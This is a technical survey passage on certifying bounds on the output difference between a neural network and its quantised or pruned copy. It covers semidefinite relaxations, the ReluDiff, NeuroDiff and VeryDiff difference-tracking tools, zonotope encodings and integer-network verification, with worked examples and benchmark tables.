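The slope constraint implies that the outputs of two matching neurons differ by no more than their sums. The sums in the first layer differ by

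s1 − s2 = W2(x1 − x2) + (W1 − W2)x1 + (b1 − b2)

which is the split from the one-weight example plus a bias term. A small gap between the inputs thus limits the gap between the sums, and the slope constraint passes that limit on to the hidden values. The next layer repeats both steps with the hidden values in place of the inputs.

The one-weight example shows this in full if we put a ReLU on each output. Write d = 0.9x1 − 0.75x2 for the difference between the sums and e = z1 − z2 for the difference between the outputs. The slope constraint is e(d − e) ≥ 0, and with multiplier 2 it gives

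e² − d² + 2e(d − e) = −(d − e)²

Adding the earlier certificate for d² ≤ γ proves e² ≤ γ, again with γ = 0.3375². The ReLU costs nothing here.

Without the cross products, the program can lose the link entirely. Let both networks compute ReLU(x) from the same x in [−1, 1], so that the true difference is zero. The slope constraint is then −(z1 − z2)² ≥ 0, which proves at once that the outputs are equal. With only the box constraint and each neuron's own constraints, the best available certificate is

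(z1 − z2)² − 1 + (1 − x²) + 2z1(x − z1) + 2z2(x − z2) = −(x − z1 − z2)²

which proves only that the outputs differ by at most 1. Subtracting the two output ranges, [0, 1] and [0, 1], gives the same bound.

No choice of multipliers gives a tighter bound. The relaxation treats products as new variables, so it allows x = z1 = z2 = 0 together with x² = 1, z1² = z2² = x·z1 = x·z2 = ½ and z1·z2 = 0. These values satisfy every single-neuron constraint and the semidefinite condition, and they make (z1 − z2)² equal to 1. They violate the cross-product constraint z1(z2 − x) ≥ 0, since the left side equals −½.

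### The matrix inequality for two networks

The full program collects all variables in one column,

v = (x1, x2, z1, z2, 1)

where z1 and z2 now contain all the hidden values of each network. Every sum, and both outputs, are linear in v, so each constraint and the bound have the form vᵀPv. Li, Drummond and Duncan's Theorem 1 adds four matrices:

P_input + P_q + P_act + P_bound ≺ 0

The sign ≺ 0 means that all eigenvalues are negative. P_input contains the box constraints with their multipliers, P_q the constraints for the rounded input, and P_act the activation constraints. P_bound expresses the claim:

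vᵀ·P_bound·v = ‖f1(x1) − f2(x2)‖² − γ − γ1‖x1‖² − γ2‖x2‖² − γx‖x1 − x2‖²

The program minimises the weighted sum of the four coefficients over all multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality.

The proof uses the S-procedure again. For any permitted pair of inputs, v contains the values produced by running both networks. Multiplying the inequality by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives four numbers whose sum is negative. The first three are sums of valid constraints with suitable multipliers, so none is negative. The fourth must therefore be negative, which is the claimed bound.

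The program treats the weights of both networks as known numbers, so quantised or pruned weights need no constraints of their own. Only the input rounding needs its own constraints, because it depends on the input. The theorem doesn't require the second network to be a copy of the first. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) uses a similar program to compare a network with a predictive controller.

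The printed matrix for the bound has a sign error that anyone implementing the theorem should correct. Its output block is negative, so the matrix represents minus the squared difference. With that sign, the bound part could never be positive for any two networks, and the program could certify false bounds. The reported coefficients are far from zero, so the code behind the experiments presumably has the right sign.

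Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and satisfy the inequality only up to a small tolerance. Requiring a strict inequality helps, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all clearly below zero stays negative definite after small numerical errors. A rigorous certificate still requires checking the final matrix in exact or interval arithmetic.

### Tests on random networks

Li, Drummond and Duncan tested the program on random ReLU networks with one input in [−1, 1], one output and ten neurons per hidden layer. They generated 100 cases for each depth from one to four hidden layers. In the general tests, the two networks and their inputs were unrelated. In the quantised tests, the second network was a copy of the first, with weights, biases and input truncated to multiples of 0.25.

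They report tightness as ln(squared difference) − ln(bound), which can't be positive if the bound is valid, yet all their values are positive. The values make sense if the formula's sign is reversed, giving ln(bound ÷ squared difference). For quantised copies with four hidden layers, the mean of 6.01 would then mean that the bound was typically about 400 times the squared difference, so its square root was about 20 times the difference itself. The table converts the other means in the same way.

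| Pair | Hidden layers | γ | γ1 | γ2 | γx | Bound ÷ actual difference | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 15 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| General | 2 | 53 | 19 | 12 | 181 | 13 | 3.0 |
| General | 3 | 613 | 352 | 259 | 1,432 | 20 | 19 |
| General | 4 | 6,775 | 7,310 | 5,345 | 16,532 | 36 | 79 |
| Quantised | 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.000 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Quantised | 2 | 28 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.000 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
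| Quantised | 3 | 559 | 190 | 5.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 20 |
| Quantised | 4 | 10,893 | 1,066 | 61 | 0.009 | 20 | 88 |

The bounds held in every test but became looser with depth. The typical ratio of the bound to the actual difference somewhat overstates this looseness, because it includes inputs where the two outputs are almost equal. At the input where the bound was tightest, it was about 1.5 times the actual difference for quantised copies with one hidden layer and about 7 times for those with four.

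This looseness explains only part of the growth in the coefficients. At |x1| = 1, the averaged coefficients for quantised copies give a bound of about 1.9 with one hidden layer and 110 with four, a 58-fold rise. The typical ratio of the bound to the actual difference rose only about fivefold, so the differences must have grown too. A step of 0.25 is very coarse for weights, and each further layer adds its own weight errors and can amplify errors from earlier layers.

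In a separate test on networks with two hidden layers, refining the step from ½ to 1/32 reduced the bound and the actual error at similar rates, so a finer grid didn't make the bound tighter relative to the error. Li, Drummond and Duncan also plotted a valid bound for a pruned network, made by setting the weights of the eight weakest hidden neurons to zero.

None of these networks had been trained on a task, and none had more than 40 hidden neurons. The tests therefore show that the method works, but not how tight its bounds would be on a trained network with hundreds of inputs.

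### What the program costs

According to Li, Drummond and Duncan, run time grows on the order of n⁶ and memory on the order of n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

The exponents come from the number of multipliers. The ReLU matrix pairs every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other, so if each network has 40 hidden neurons, there are 1,600 pairs for each kind of cross product. The number of unknowns grows as n². At each step, the solver stores and solves a system of linear equations in these unknowns, which takes memory of order (n²)² and time of order (n²)³.

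In the experiments, doubling the hidden neurons from 20 to 40 multiplied the run time for quantised copies by 26, less than the 64 predicted by n⁶ growth, probably because fixed overheads matter in small problems. If run time did grow as n⁶ from there, a run that takes 88 seconds with 40 neurons would take about six months with the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, and would need 3,200 times the memory.

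That estimate applies to the program with all pairs. Keeping only the cross products between matching neurons would cut the number of pairs from 1,600 to 40 and still include every term in the slope constraints. Some bounds would become looser, but nobody has measured by how much.

Results for single networks suggest that a simpler program could be practical. Khalife and colleagues bounded the outputs of ACAS Xu networks using each neuron's exact ReLU constraints and no cross products, which took about 8.3 seconds of solver time per bound. If solver time grows as n⁶, a program for two such networks would take about nine minutes per bound, plus the time for the cross products between them.

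They saved time by first computing a range for each neuron's sum. If the range was entirely below zero, the neuron's output was always zero, so they deleted the neuron. If the range was entirely above zero, the output equaled the sum and needed no constraint. Li, Drummond and Duncan's program doesn't include these ranges, but they could be added as box constraints on the hidden values.

### Tighter programs for single networks

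Recent work has made semidefinite verification tighter and faster, but it has concentrated on single networks. It is unclear whether each advance would carry over to a pair.

**Cross products within one network.** On the same ACAS Xu networks, Khalife and colleagues grouped neurons into blocks of up to ten and added the cross products within each block. For one of the test problem's standard input regions, this reduced the average range of the first output from 182 to 128 but raised the solver time from 8.3 to 239 seconds per bound. Also tightening the ranges of the hidden values reduced the average output range to 93. α-CROWN, a widely used verifier that bounds each activation between straight lines, gave an average range of 373 in about three seconds per network.

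The constraints in these blocks come from *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which characterises all the quadratic constraints without linear or constant terms that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. For n neurons, a candidate constraint must pass 2ⁿ tests, one for each on/off pattern of the neurons. Each test requires a quadratic form to be non-negative for all non-negative inputs. This property, called copositivity, is itself hard to check, so Khalife and colleagues use a subset of the constraints that a semidefinite program can handle.

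Only the ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−s), satisfy the complete set of constraints. Constraints without linear terms can't distinguish between them, because changing the sign of every variable leaves those constraints unchanged. The two-network program can rule out the mirror image with the linear constraint z ≥ 0, which it can express because v ends in a 1.

Because one false constraint can make a certificate false, Khalife and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to check their tailored constraints on clamping, independently of the numerical solver. They also verified the clamping and tanh constraints with two automated theorem provers. A similar check could cover the rounding constraints of a particular chip, though Khalife and colleagues haven't yet extended the verification to floating-point errors.

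*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which the semidefinite bound for a network with one hidden layer equals the true maximum. For inputs in a box, the bound is exact for a single neuron and for networks with a diagonal weight matrix, in which each neuron receives only its own input.

In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) allow neurons to share some inputs. They consider only neurons that can be either on or off for inputs in the box, and let each share inputs with at most one other. The two neurons must depend on their shared inputs through a single common number. Each neuron's unshared inputs must also be able to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are. Under these conditions, and a further one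 on the output being bounded, a larger semidefinite program with degree-four polynomials is exact.

For inputs in a box, neither result covers a network and its copy. If both receive the same input, we can treat them as one network with twice as many neurons, whose output is the difference between their outputs. Even if the original's weight matrix is diagonal, each neuron shares its only input with its counterpart in the copy, so neither has an input of its own and the switching condition fails. In an ordinary network, every neuron shares inputs with many others.

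**Non-negative products.** In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's sum into its positive part z and its negative part z − s, and require the product of any two parts to be non-negative. The relaxation is called *doubly non-negative* because the matrix of products has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. It includes all the cross products in the table and the missing product (z − s)(z′ − s′), so Li, Drummond and Duncan's program already uses part of this relaxation between two networks.

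The bound is much looser without the non-negative products. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues cite earlier tests where leaving them out gave relative errors between 100 and 10,000. In their own tests on small random networks, the doubly non-negative bound was exact in all but two cases, while the standard semidefinite bound became looser as the networks grew. It is an open question whether the doubly non-negative bound stays nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

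The standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. To avoid this, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows with n instead of n². This makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum whose value isn't a valid bound. A second step therefore searches for multipliers that prove the solution is globally optimal. For networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method found the exact answer in 95% of queries, and the second step confirmed those answers.

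This second step still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method doesn't yet scale. The two-network theorem has an advantage here because any multipliers that satisfy its matrix inequality prove a bound. If the solver stops early, the certificate is still valid but looser.

### Lipschitz programs and two runs of one network

Programs that compute Lipschitz constants come closest to the two-network problem, because they compare two runs of one network. The best known, LipSDP, uses *incremental* quadratic constraints, which involve only the differences s1 − s2 and z1 − z2 between the runs. The slope constraint is the standard example of an incremental constraint.

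When two networks have identical weights and biases, the difference between their sums in any layer is W times the difference between their values from the layer before. LipSDP can therefore use one set of differences instead of two sets of hidden values, which halves the side of the matrix. Because the running time grows as n⁶, this makes it 64 times shorter. This simplification doesn't work for networks with different weights, because the difference then includes the term (W1 − W2)z1, which depends on the hidden values.

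The multipliers also have to be chosen carefully. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the LipSDP condition with a diagonal matrix of multipliers, one per neuron, and notes that this differs from the original theorem. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived the complete set of incremental constraints for ReLUs, which includes more than the slope constraint. In a simple example that they describe as academic, the complete set gave a tighter Lipschitz bound than the usual constraints.

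LipSDP finds all multipliers at once using one large matrix that grows with the network's depth. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) explains that a method called ECLipsE splits this matrix into one smaller condition per layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in tests, and that another variant, EP-LipSDP, turns the program into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the optimal bound.

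These faster programs can already help with linked inputs if we split the output difference:

f1(x1) − f2(x2) = [f1(x1) − f2(x1)] + [f2(x1) − f2(x2)]

The first bracket compares the two networks on the same input, so bounding it involves no rounding. The second compares two runs of the copy, so its size is at most the copy's Lipschitz constant times the gap between the inputs. This is the same split as in the one-weight example, where it gives the exact bound. For larger networks the sum can be loose, because the two brackets may reach their maxima at different inputs.

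Semidefinite relaxations have been used on much larger single networks when combined with faster methods. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses one to tighten the straight-line bounds of α-CROWN when the input change is limited in Euclidean length. Its bounds are nearly as tight as those of full semidefinite programs on networks with more than 65,000 neurons, over 1,600 times as many as in the largest networks that Li, Drummond and Duncan compared.

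## Tracking the difference layer by layer

The split into a weight error and an input error can also bound the output difference without a semidefinite program, by passing limits from one layer to the next. This takes a few matrix multiplications per layer instead of one large matrix inequality. Researchers have used it on networks with about 4,000 hidden neurons, while Li, Drummond and Duncan tested their semidefinite program on networks with at most 40 hidden neurons.

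### The difference identity

The method rests on the same identity that carries the link through a layer in the semidefinite program. For matching layers with inputs x1 and x2, leaving out the biases, it is

W1x1 − W2x2 = W2(x1 − x2) + (W1 − W2)x1

The first term comes from the previous layer's difference, and the second from this layer's weight error. The difference therefore stays small when the weights are similar and the inputs are close.

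Tracking methods give each pair of matching neurons a *difference neuron*, a variable equal to the difference between their values. They compute its limits from those of the difference neurons in the previous layer. They also need limits on the values in the networks, because the second term contains x1.

Small differences can still grow with depth. Suppose each layer at most doubles the difference it receives, and its weight error adds at most 0.1. If the two networks start from identical inputs, the upper bounds on their difference after the first, second and third layers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. If the inputs are 0.25 apart, the bounds are 0.6, 1.3 and 2.7. If the copy also rounds its hidden values, the rounding adds another error at every layer.

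The input link sets the starting value of x1 − x2:

- For identical inputs, it is zero.
- For a quantised copy, it is the rounding error, between −Δ and Δ for truncation toward zero.
- For a bounded difference, it is anything between −δ and δ.

If the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, truncation can only lower them. The starting value then lies between 0 and Δ, a range half as wide.

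### The ReLU step

Let s1 and s2 be the sums of two matching neurons. Their difference is d = s1 − s2 before the ReLU and e = ReLU(s1) − ReLU(s2) after it. The slope constraint, e(d − e) ≥ 0, means that e lies between 0 and d.

If d is never negative, this means 0 ≤ e ≤ d, and if d is never positive, d ≤ e ≤ 0. When d can have either sign and ranges from d⁻ < 0 to d⁺ > 0, the simplest valid bound is the interval d⁻ ≤ e ≤ d⁺. But a fixed interval discards the information about how e depends on the input. Two straight lines keep part of it:

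d⁻(d⁺ − d)/(d⁺ − d⁻) ≤ e ≤ d⁺(d − d⁻)/(d⁺ − d⁻)

As d increases from d⁻ to d⁺, the upper line rises from 0 to d⁺ and the lower line rises from d⁻ to 0. The average gap between the lines over this range is half the width of the interval.

Sometimes the limits on s1 and s2 give more information. Call a neuron *active* if its sum is positive for every permitted input, *inactive* if its sum is never positive, and *unstable* otherwise. There are nine combinations:

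| Neuron in f1 | Neuron in f2 | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| active | inactive | s1 |
| inactive | active | −s2 |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(s1) |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(s2) |
| active | unstable | the smaller of s1 and d |
| unstable | active | the larger of −s2 and d |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

If neither neuron is unstable, the result is exact and linear. If one neuron is unstable and the other inactive, an ordinary single-network relaxation is enough. The remaining three combinations need a relaxation of the difference itself.

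### A two-neuron example

Take an original network with one input x1 in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons, A with weight 0.9 and B with weight −0.6. The output is the sum of the two hidden values. Truncation toward zero with Δ = 0.25 gives the copy the weights 0.75 and −0.5 and the input x2 = q(x1). Write r = x1 − x2 for the rounding error. By the difference identity, the differences before the ReLU are

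d_A = 0.15x1 + 0.75r, between −0.3375 and 0.3375

d_B = −0.1x1 − 0.5r, between −0.225 and 0.225

All four neurons are unstable. If we keep only intervals, the output difference is at most 0.3375 + 0.225 = 0.5625 in size. The straight lines give

e_A = 0.5d_A ± 0.16875 and e_B = 0.5d_B ± 0.1125

where ± marks the lower and upper line. In the sum, the errors of A and B partly cancel, because d_A + d_B is only 0.05x1 + 0.25r, at most 0.1125 in size. The output difference is therefore at most 0.05625 + 0.28125 = 0.3375.

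The table repeats the calculation for the other two links.

| Link | Starting value r | Intervals | Straight lines | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs | 0 | ±0.25 | ±0.15 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Quantised copy, Δ = 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | ±0.5625 | ±0.3375 | 0 to 0.3375 |
| Bounded difference, δ = 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | ±0.5625 | ±0.3375 | −0.1875 to 0.3375 |

The straight lines give exact upper limits in all three cases, but loose lower limits. Subtracting the exact output ranges, [0, 0.9] and [0, 0.75], bounds the difference between −0.75 and 0.9 for every link. For the quantised copy, treating positive and negative inputs separately gives the exact range, because every neuron is then stable and the rounding error has the same sign as the input.

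### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Paulsen and colleagues introduced this kind of tracking in their 2020 tool, ReluDiff. It keeps symbolic expressions in the inputs as long as neurons are stable, but replaces them with numerical intervals at unstable ones. If both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign, the published algorithm computes one of its bounds from a neuron's own sum instead of from d, because Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter bound when they submitted the paper.

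ReluDiff was tested on 49 networks, including the 45 ACAS Xu networks, by comparing each with a copy whose weights had been truncated from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the two single-network tools tested proved more than 413. ReluDiff proved a smaller share on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. When every pixel could change by three of its 255 grey levels, it proved 22 of 100 properties and the other tools proved none.

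Later the same year, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaced the intervals with straight lines. It also introduced new symbols for some of the difference neurons. If a later layer adds one multiple of such a symbol and subtracts another, part of the relaxation error cancels. Each symbol makes the matrices larger, so NeuroDiff limits the number of symbols and gives priority to neurons in early layers, whose errors have the most layers to grow through.

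Their small example shows the benefit of each step. The network has two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its weights are rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting separately computed bounds | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff's intervals | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Straight lines | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Straight lines and a new symbol | −1.65 to 1.18 |

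On the large MNIST network, the two improvements also helped more together than the sum of their separate effects. When every pixel could change by eight grey levels, one pass of an improved ReluDiff certified an average bound of 3.80 on the difference. New symbols alone reduced this to 3.77 and straight lines alone to 2.39, but together they reduced it to 1.30. In another test on this network, where 24 pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties within the time limit and the improved ReluDiff proved one.

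### VeryDiff and its three zonotopes

VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, gives every relaxed ReLU its own symbol. It represents sets of values as *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + Gt, with every entry of t between −1 and 1

where c is a fixed centre and G a fixed matrix, whose columns are called *generators*. The range [0, 1], for example, is 0.5 + 0.5t. The limits of a coordinate are its centre plus and minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G. A linear layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope without any loss, and each unstable ReLU adds a generator for the relaxation error.

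VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the networks in lock-step, Z1 for the original's values, Z2 for the copy's and ZΔ for the difference:

1. Set Z1 and Z2 to the zonotope of permitted inputs and ZΔ to zero.
2. At a linear layer, replace ZΔ by W1·ZΔ + (W1 − W2)·Z2 + (b1 − b2). Then pass Z1 and Z2 through their own layers.
3. At a ReLU layer, relax Z1 and Z2 separately, then update each coordinate of ZΔ according to the nine combinations.
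4. At the output, check whether the limits of ZΔ are within ε. If they are not, split the input set in half and start again on each half.

Step 2 is the difference identity with the roles of the networks exchanged.

Subtracting Z2 from Z1 at the end would be much looser, because every unstable ReLU adds separate generators to Z1 and Z2, and these cannot cancel the way the shared input generators can.

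The zonotope form loses a little precision at the ReLU. One new generator describes a band of constant width, so the two bounding lines must be parallel. If d ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, NeuroDiff's lines are 0.2 apart on average, and VeryDiff's are 0.3 apart everywhere. When d⁻ = −d⁺, as in the two-neuron example, both methods give the same lines.

The soundness theorem covers each input individually. Choose any values v for the entries of t that describe the input, which picks out one input x, and let the other entries vary. Then

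f1(x) ∈ Z1(v), f2(x) ∈ Z2(v) and f1(x) − f2(x) ∈ ZΔ(v)

If the bounds of ZΔ are within ε, the networks are ε-equivalent on the whole input set. The method is sound, but Teuber and colleagues give no completeness guarantee, because VeryDiff splits only along the input coordinates.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence tools has a principled argument for soundness in floating-point arithmetic. ReluDiff rounds its own limits outward, but this doesn't account for rounding errors in the networks' computations. Teuber and colleagues therefore left ReluDiff's 16-bit copies out of their tests and used pruned networks instead.

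### Linked inputs as zonotopes

VeryDiff assumes identical inputs, so ZΔ starts at zero. Other links need more care, because the three starting zonotopes must agree with each other. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* works through the encodings for two inputs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1:

- Setting both inputs to 0.5 + 0.5t₁ and the difference to 0.1t₂ is unsound. The inputs are then always equal, so the analysis misses pairs such as 0 and 0.1.
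- Giving each input its own generator, 0.5t₁ and 0.5t₂, makes the difference 0.5t₁ − 0.5t₂, which can be as large as 1.
- Setting the second input to 0.5 + 0.5t₁ + 0.1t₂ is sound but allows values from −0.1 to 1.1.

The encoding that works splits the perturbation equally between the two inputs:

x1 = 0.5 + 0.45t₁ + 0.05t₂

x2 = 0.5 + 0.45t₁ + 0.05t₃

x1 − x2 = 0.05t₂ − 0.05t₃

These expressions describe exactly the permitted pairs, which the paper confirms with the proof assistant Isabelle. The paper uses the encoding for two runs of one network. But the rules for the linear and ReLU layers are sound for any pair of values that the three zonotopes contain, so the encoding should also work for two different networks. With Δ in place of 0.1, it would cover a quantised copy whose input stays in the same box.

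### VeryDiff's results for ε-equivalence

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with two specialised equivalence tools (NNEquiv and MILPEquiv), two general verifiers (Marabou and α,β-CROWN) and NeuroDiff. For ACAS Xu, the second network lacked 5% to 30% of the original's neurons and ε was 0.05. For MNIST, it lacked 5% and ε was 1. Each tool had two minutes per query on one processor core. NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, so Teuber and colleagues compared it with VeryDiff separately on that weaker property. The median speedups cover the queries that both tools solved, by proof or counterexample.

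| Networks | Other tool | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | NNEquiv | 150 | 37 | 37.3 |
| ACAS Xu | MILPEquiv | 150 | 16 | 7,224.8 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 150 | 110 | 141.3 |
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15.4 |
| MNIST | NNEquiv | 352 | 0 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 352 | 10 | 183.9 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 516.9 |
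| ACAS Xu, one output | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| MNIST, one output | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

The median speedup was above 10 in eight of the nine comparisons and 4.5 in the ninth. The speedup of 516.9 is probably too high because α,β-CROWN's MNIST settings reserve 80% of its time for tightening the limits on individual neurons, so the numbers of proofs are a better measure there.

Tracking the difference doesn't explain all of this lead. When Teuber and colleagues switched it off and had VeryDiff subtract Z2 from Z1 instead, the number of MNIST proofs fell from 352 to 23. The number of ACAS Xu proofs fell only from 150 to 149, and the version without tracking was slightly faster on the typical query. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a few splits may leave most of their neurons stable, and subtraction loses little precision when neurons are stable. An MNIST network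 has far too many inputs to split one by one. Tracking can even slow VeryDiff down when the property is that both networks choose the same class.

### The case for product networks

The alternative to a specialised tool is a *product network*, which places the two networks side by side and subtracts their outputs in a final layer. A general verifier can bound this difference. When the two inputs differ by a bounded amount, the product network takes x1 and the gap r as its inputs, and passes x1 to the first network and x1 − r to the second.

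Product networks don't require the two original networks to have matching neurons or even equal depth, and benefit from every improvement in general verifiers. Paulsen and colleagues found them inefficient with the tools of 2020. According to Teuber and colleagues, Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged that view in 2024 with a method that verifies product networks using α,β-CROWN.

General verifiers have also become easier to use for such problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first and that VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the standard query format, can declare several networks in one query. Users can therefore state a relational property directly, but the format doesn't make a verifier track the differences between the networks.

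The MNIST comparison is the best evidence against relying on product networks, since Teuber and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN and Marabou the problem as a product network. VeryDiff proved twice as many properties as α,β-CROWN, and its results without tracking the difference show that tracking was essential. On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff's lead is little evidence for tracking, because VeryDiff proved almost as many properties without it.

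A current comparison might also be more favourable to α,β-CROWN. This one dates from 2024 and ran on one processor core, whereas α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors and used one in the 2026 competition. Even so, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. It makes sense to search for a counterexample with a general tool first, then use difference tracking for the proof if the weights are similar. Teuber and colleagues suggest building difference tracking into general verifiers.

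### Where tracking fails

Tracking the difference between two networks requires every layer to have a counterpart in the other network. If one network has more layers, there is no obvious way to pair the layers. Different widths are less of a problem, because dummy neurons can pad the narrower layer.

The bound also depends on the order of the neurons. A copy of the original network from the two-neuron example could have the same weights but with A and B in the opposite order. Both networks compute the same function and receive the same input x, but the difference identity now pairs 0.9x with −0.6x, so the differences before the ReLU are 1.5x and −1.5x. Using straight lines to bound the differences after the ReLU then gives ±1.5 for the output difference, which is always zero. Subtracting the two output ranges gives a tighter bound of ±0.9. Restoring the order before verification solves the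 problem, but two networks trained separately may have no order in which their neurons match.

Retraining gradually weakens the match between the two networks. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights of their MNIST networks and then retrained them to recover accuracy. Tracking still increased the number of proofs from 106 to 484. On small networks that classify rice grains, tracking made the typical proof more than 100 times faster when the absolute weight differences totaled less than 20, but the speedup shrank as the differences grew. Networks with four hidden layers also gained less than those with two, partly because relaxation errors accumulate from layer to layer.

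Quantisation may keep matching neurons more similar than pruning does. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed copy. These parts are combinations of active and inactive neurons that rule out a violation. They remained valid relatively often for quantised copies, which suggests that most neurons kept their states. Many also remained valid for pruned copies, but pruning could make matching neurons less similar and increase the computation needed to find a proof.

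## Networks whose hidden values are quantised too

A chip that computes only with integers rounds every hidden value as well as the weights and the input. The difference-tracking tools ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff treat the copy's hidden values as exact, so their certificates don't cover such a chip.

### What rounding and clamping add

Rounding a hidden value to the nearest number with F fractional bits adds an error of at most half a step, or 2^(−F−1), which is 0.125 for F = 2. Later layers can amplify this error like any other difference. In the earlier example, where each layer at most doubles the difference and adds a weight error of at most 0.1, the bounds after the first three layers were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for identical inputs. If each layer also rounds with F = 2, they become 0.225, 0.675 and 1.575.

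Clamping can make matching neurons output different values even when their sums are equal. With four bits, two of them fractional and none for the sign, the largest hidden value is 3.75. If both neurons have the sum 5, the original outputs 5 and the copy outputs 3.75. The slope constraint rules out such a difference, so it holds for two ordinary ReLUs but not when one neuron is clamped.

The original's neuron is still active, inactive or unstable, but the copy's sum has six cases. It can stay below zero, stay between zero and the upper limit t, stay above t, cross only zero, cross only t, or cross both. An analysis therefore has to consider 3 × 6 = 18 combinations, compared with nine for two ReLU networks.

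### The integer model

Zhang and colleagues define the copy entirely in integers. The weights, biases, inputs and hidden values can each have their own number format. With hats for integers, a hidden layer computes

ẑ = clamp(round(2^a · Ŵẑ′ + 2^(F−F_b) · b̂), 0, 2^Q − 1)

where ẑ′ holds the values from the previous layer, Q is the number of bits of a hidden value, and F_b is the number of fractional bits of the biases. The factor 2^a brings the products back to the scale of the hidden values. If the weights have F_w fractional bits and the inputs F_in, then a = F − F_w − F_in in the first hidden layer and −F_w in later ones. The clamp at zero does the work of the ReLU. The output layer doesn't round, and multiplying its result by 2^(−F) makes it comparable with the original's output.

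Their toy network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. In the original network, the hidden neurons have weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.7, 0.8), and the output weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Quantising to four bits, two of them fractional, changes the hidden weights to (1.25, −0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), or (5, −1) and (−3, 3) as integers. The output weights become 0.25 and 0.75.

For the integer input (9, 6), the original receives (9/15, 6/15) = (0.6, 0.4). Its hidden values are 0.64 and 0, and its output is 0.192. The copy computes (5·9 − 6)/16 = 2.4375, which rounds to 2, and (−3·9 + 3·6)/16 = −0.5625, which rounds to −1 and clamps to 0. Its output is 2/16 = 0.125, so the error is 0.067.

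This is the largest error at radius 1, meaning over the nine integer inputs within one step of (9, 6), when halves round up. At (9, 5) the first sum is exactly 2.5, and a chip that rounds halves to the nearest even integer would have an error of 0.071 there. With weight-only quantisation, the largest error is 0.044.

### The first stage of QEBVerif

QEBVerif first bounds the difference, taken here as the copy's value minus the original's, in one pass through the layers, starting at the input. Both inputs come from the same integer x̂, so rounding causes no difference between them, but the two networks scale it differently. For a four-bit input, the original divides x̂ by 15, the largest four-bit integer, so that its inputs run from 0 to 1, while the copy's fixed-point format divides x̂ by 16. The starting difference is therefore x̂/16 − x̂/15 = −x̂/240. For eight bits, the divisors are 255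 and 256, and the difference is much smaller.

The next step applies the difference identity to a layer's weighted sums and widens the result by the rounding error:

d = W2·(previous difference) + (W2 − W1)·(original's previous value) + (b2 − b1) ± 2^(−F−1)

At radius 3 around (9, 6), the first hidden neuron's difference lies between −0.194 and 0.133. This range is 0.3275 wide, of which 0.25 comes from the rounding term.

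The activation step then picks a rule according to the combination of states. Write s1 for the original's sum.

| Original's neuron | Copy's sum | Difference after the activation |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | anywhere | the copy's clamped value |
| active | stays between 0 and t | d |
| active | stays above t | t − s1 |
| active | crosses 0 only | the larger of d and −s1 |
| active | crosses t only | the smaller of d and t − s1 |

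The rules for unstable neurons in the original are similar but longer. Zhang and colleagues prove that these rules are sound when hidden values are unsigned, which is the natural format after a ReLU.

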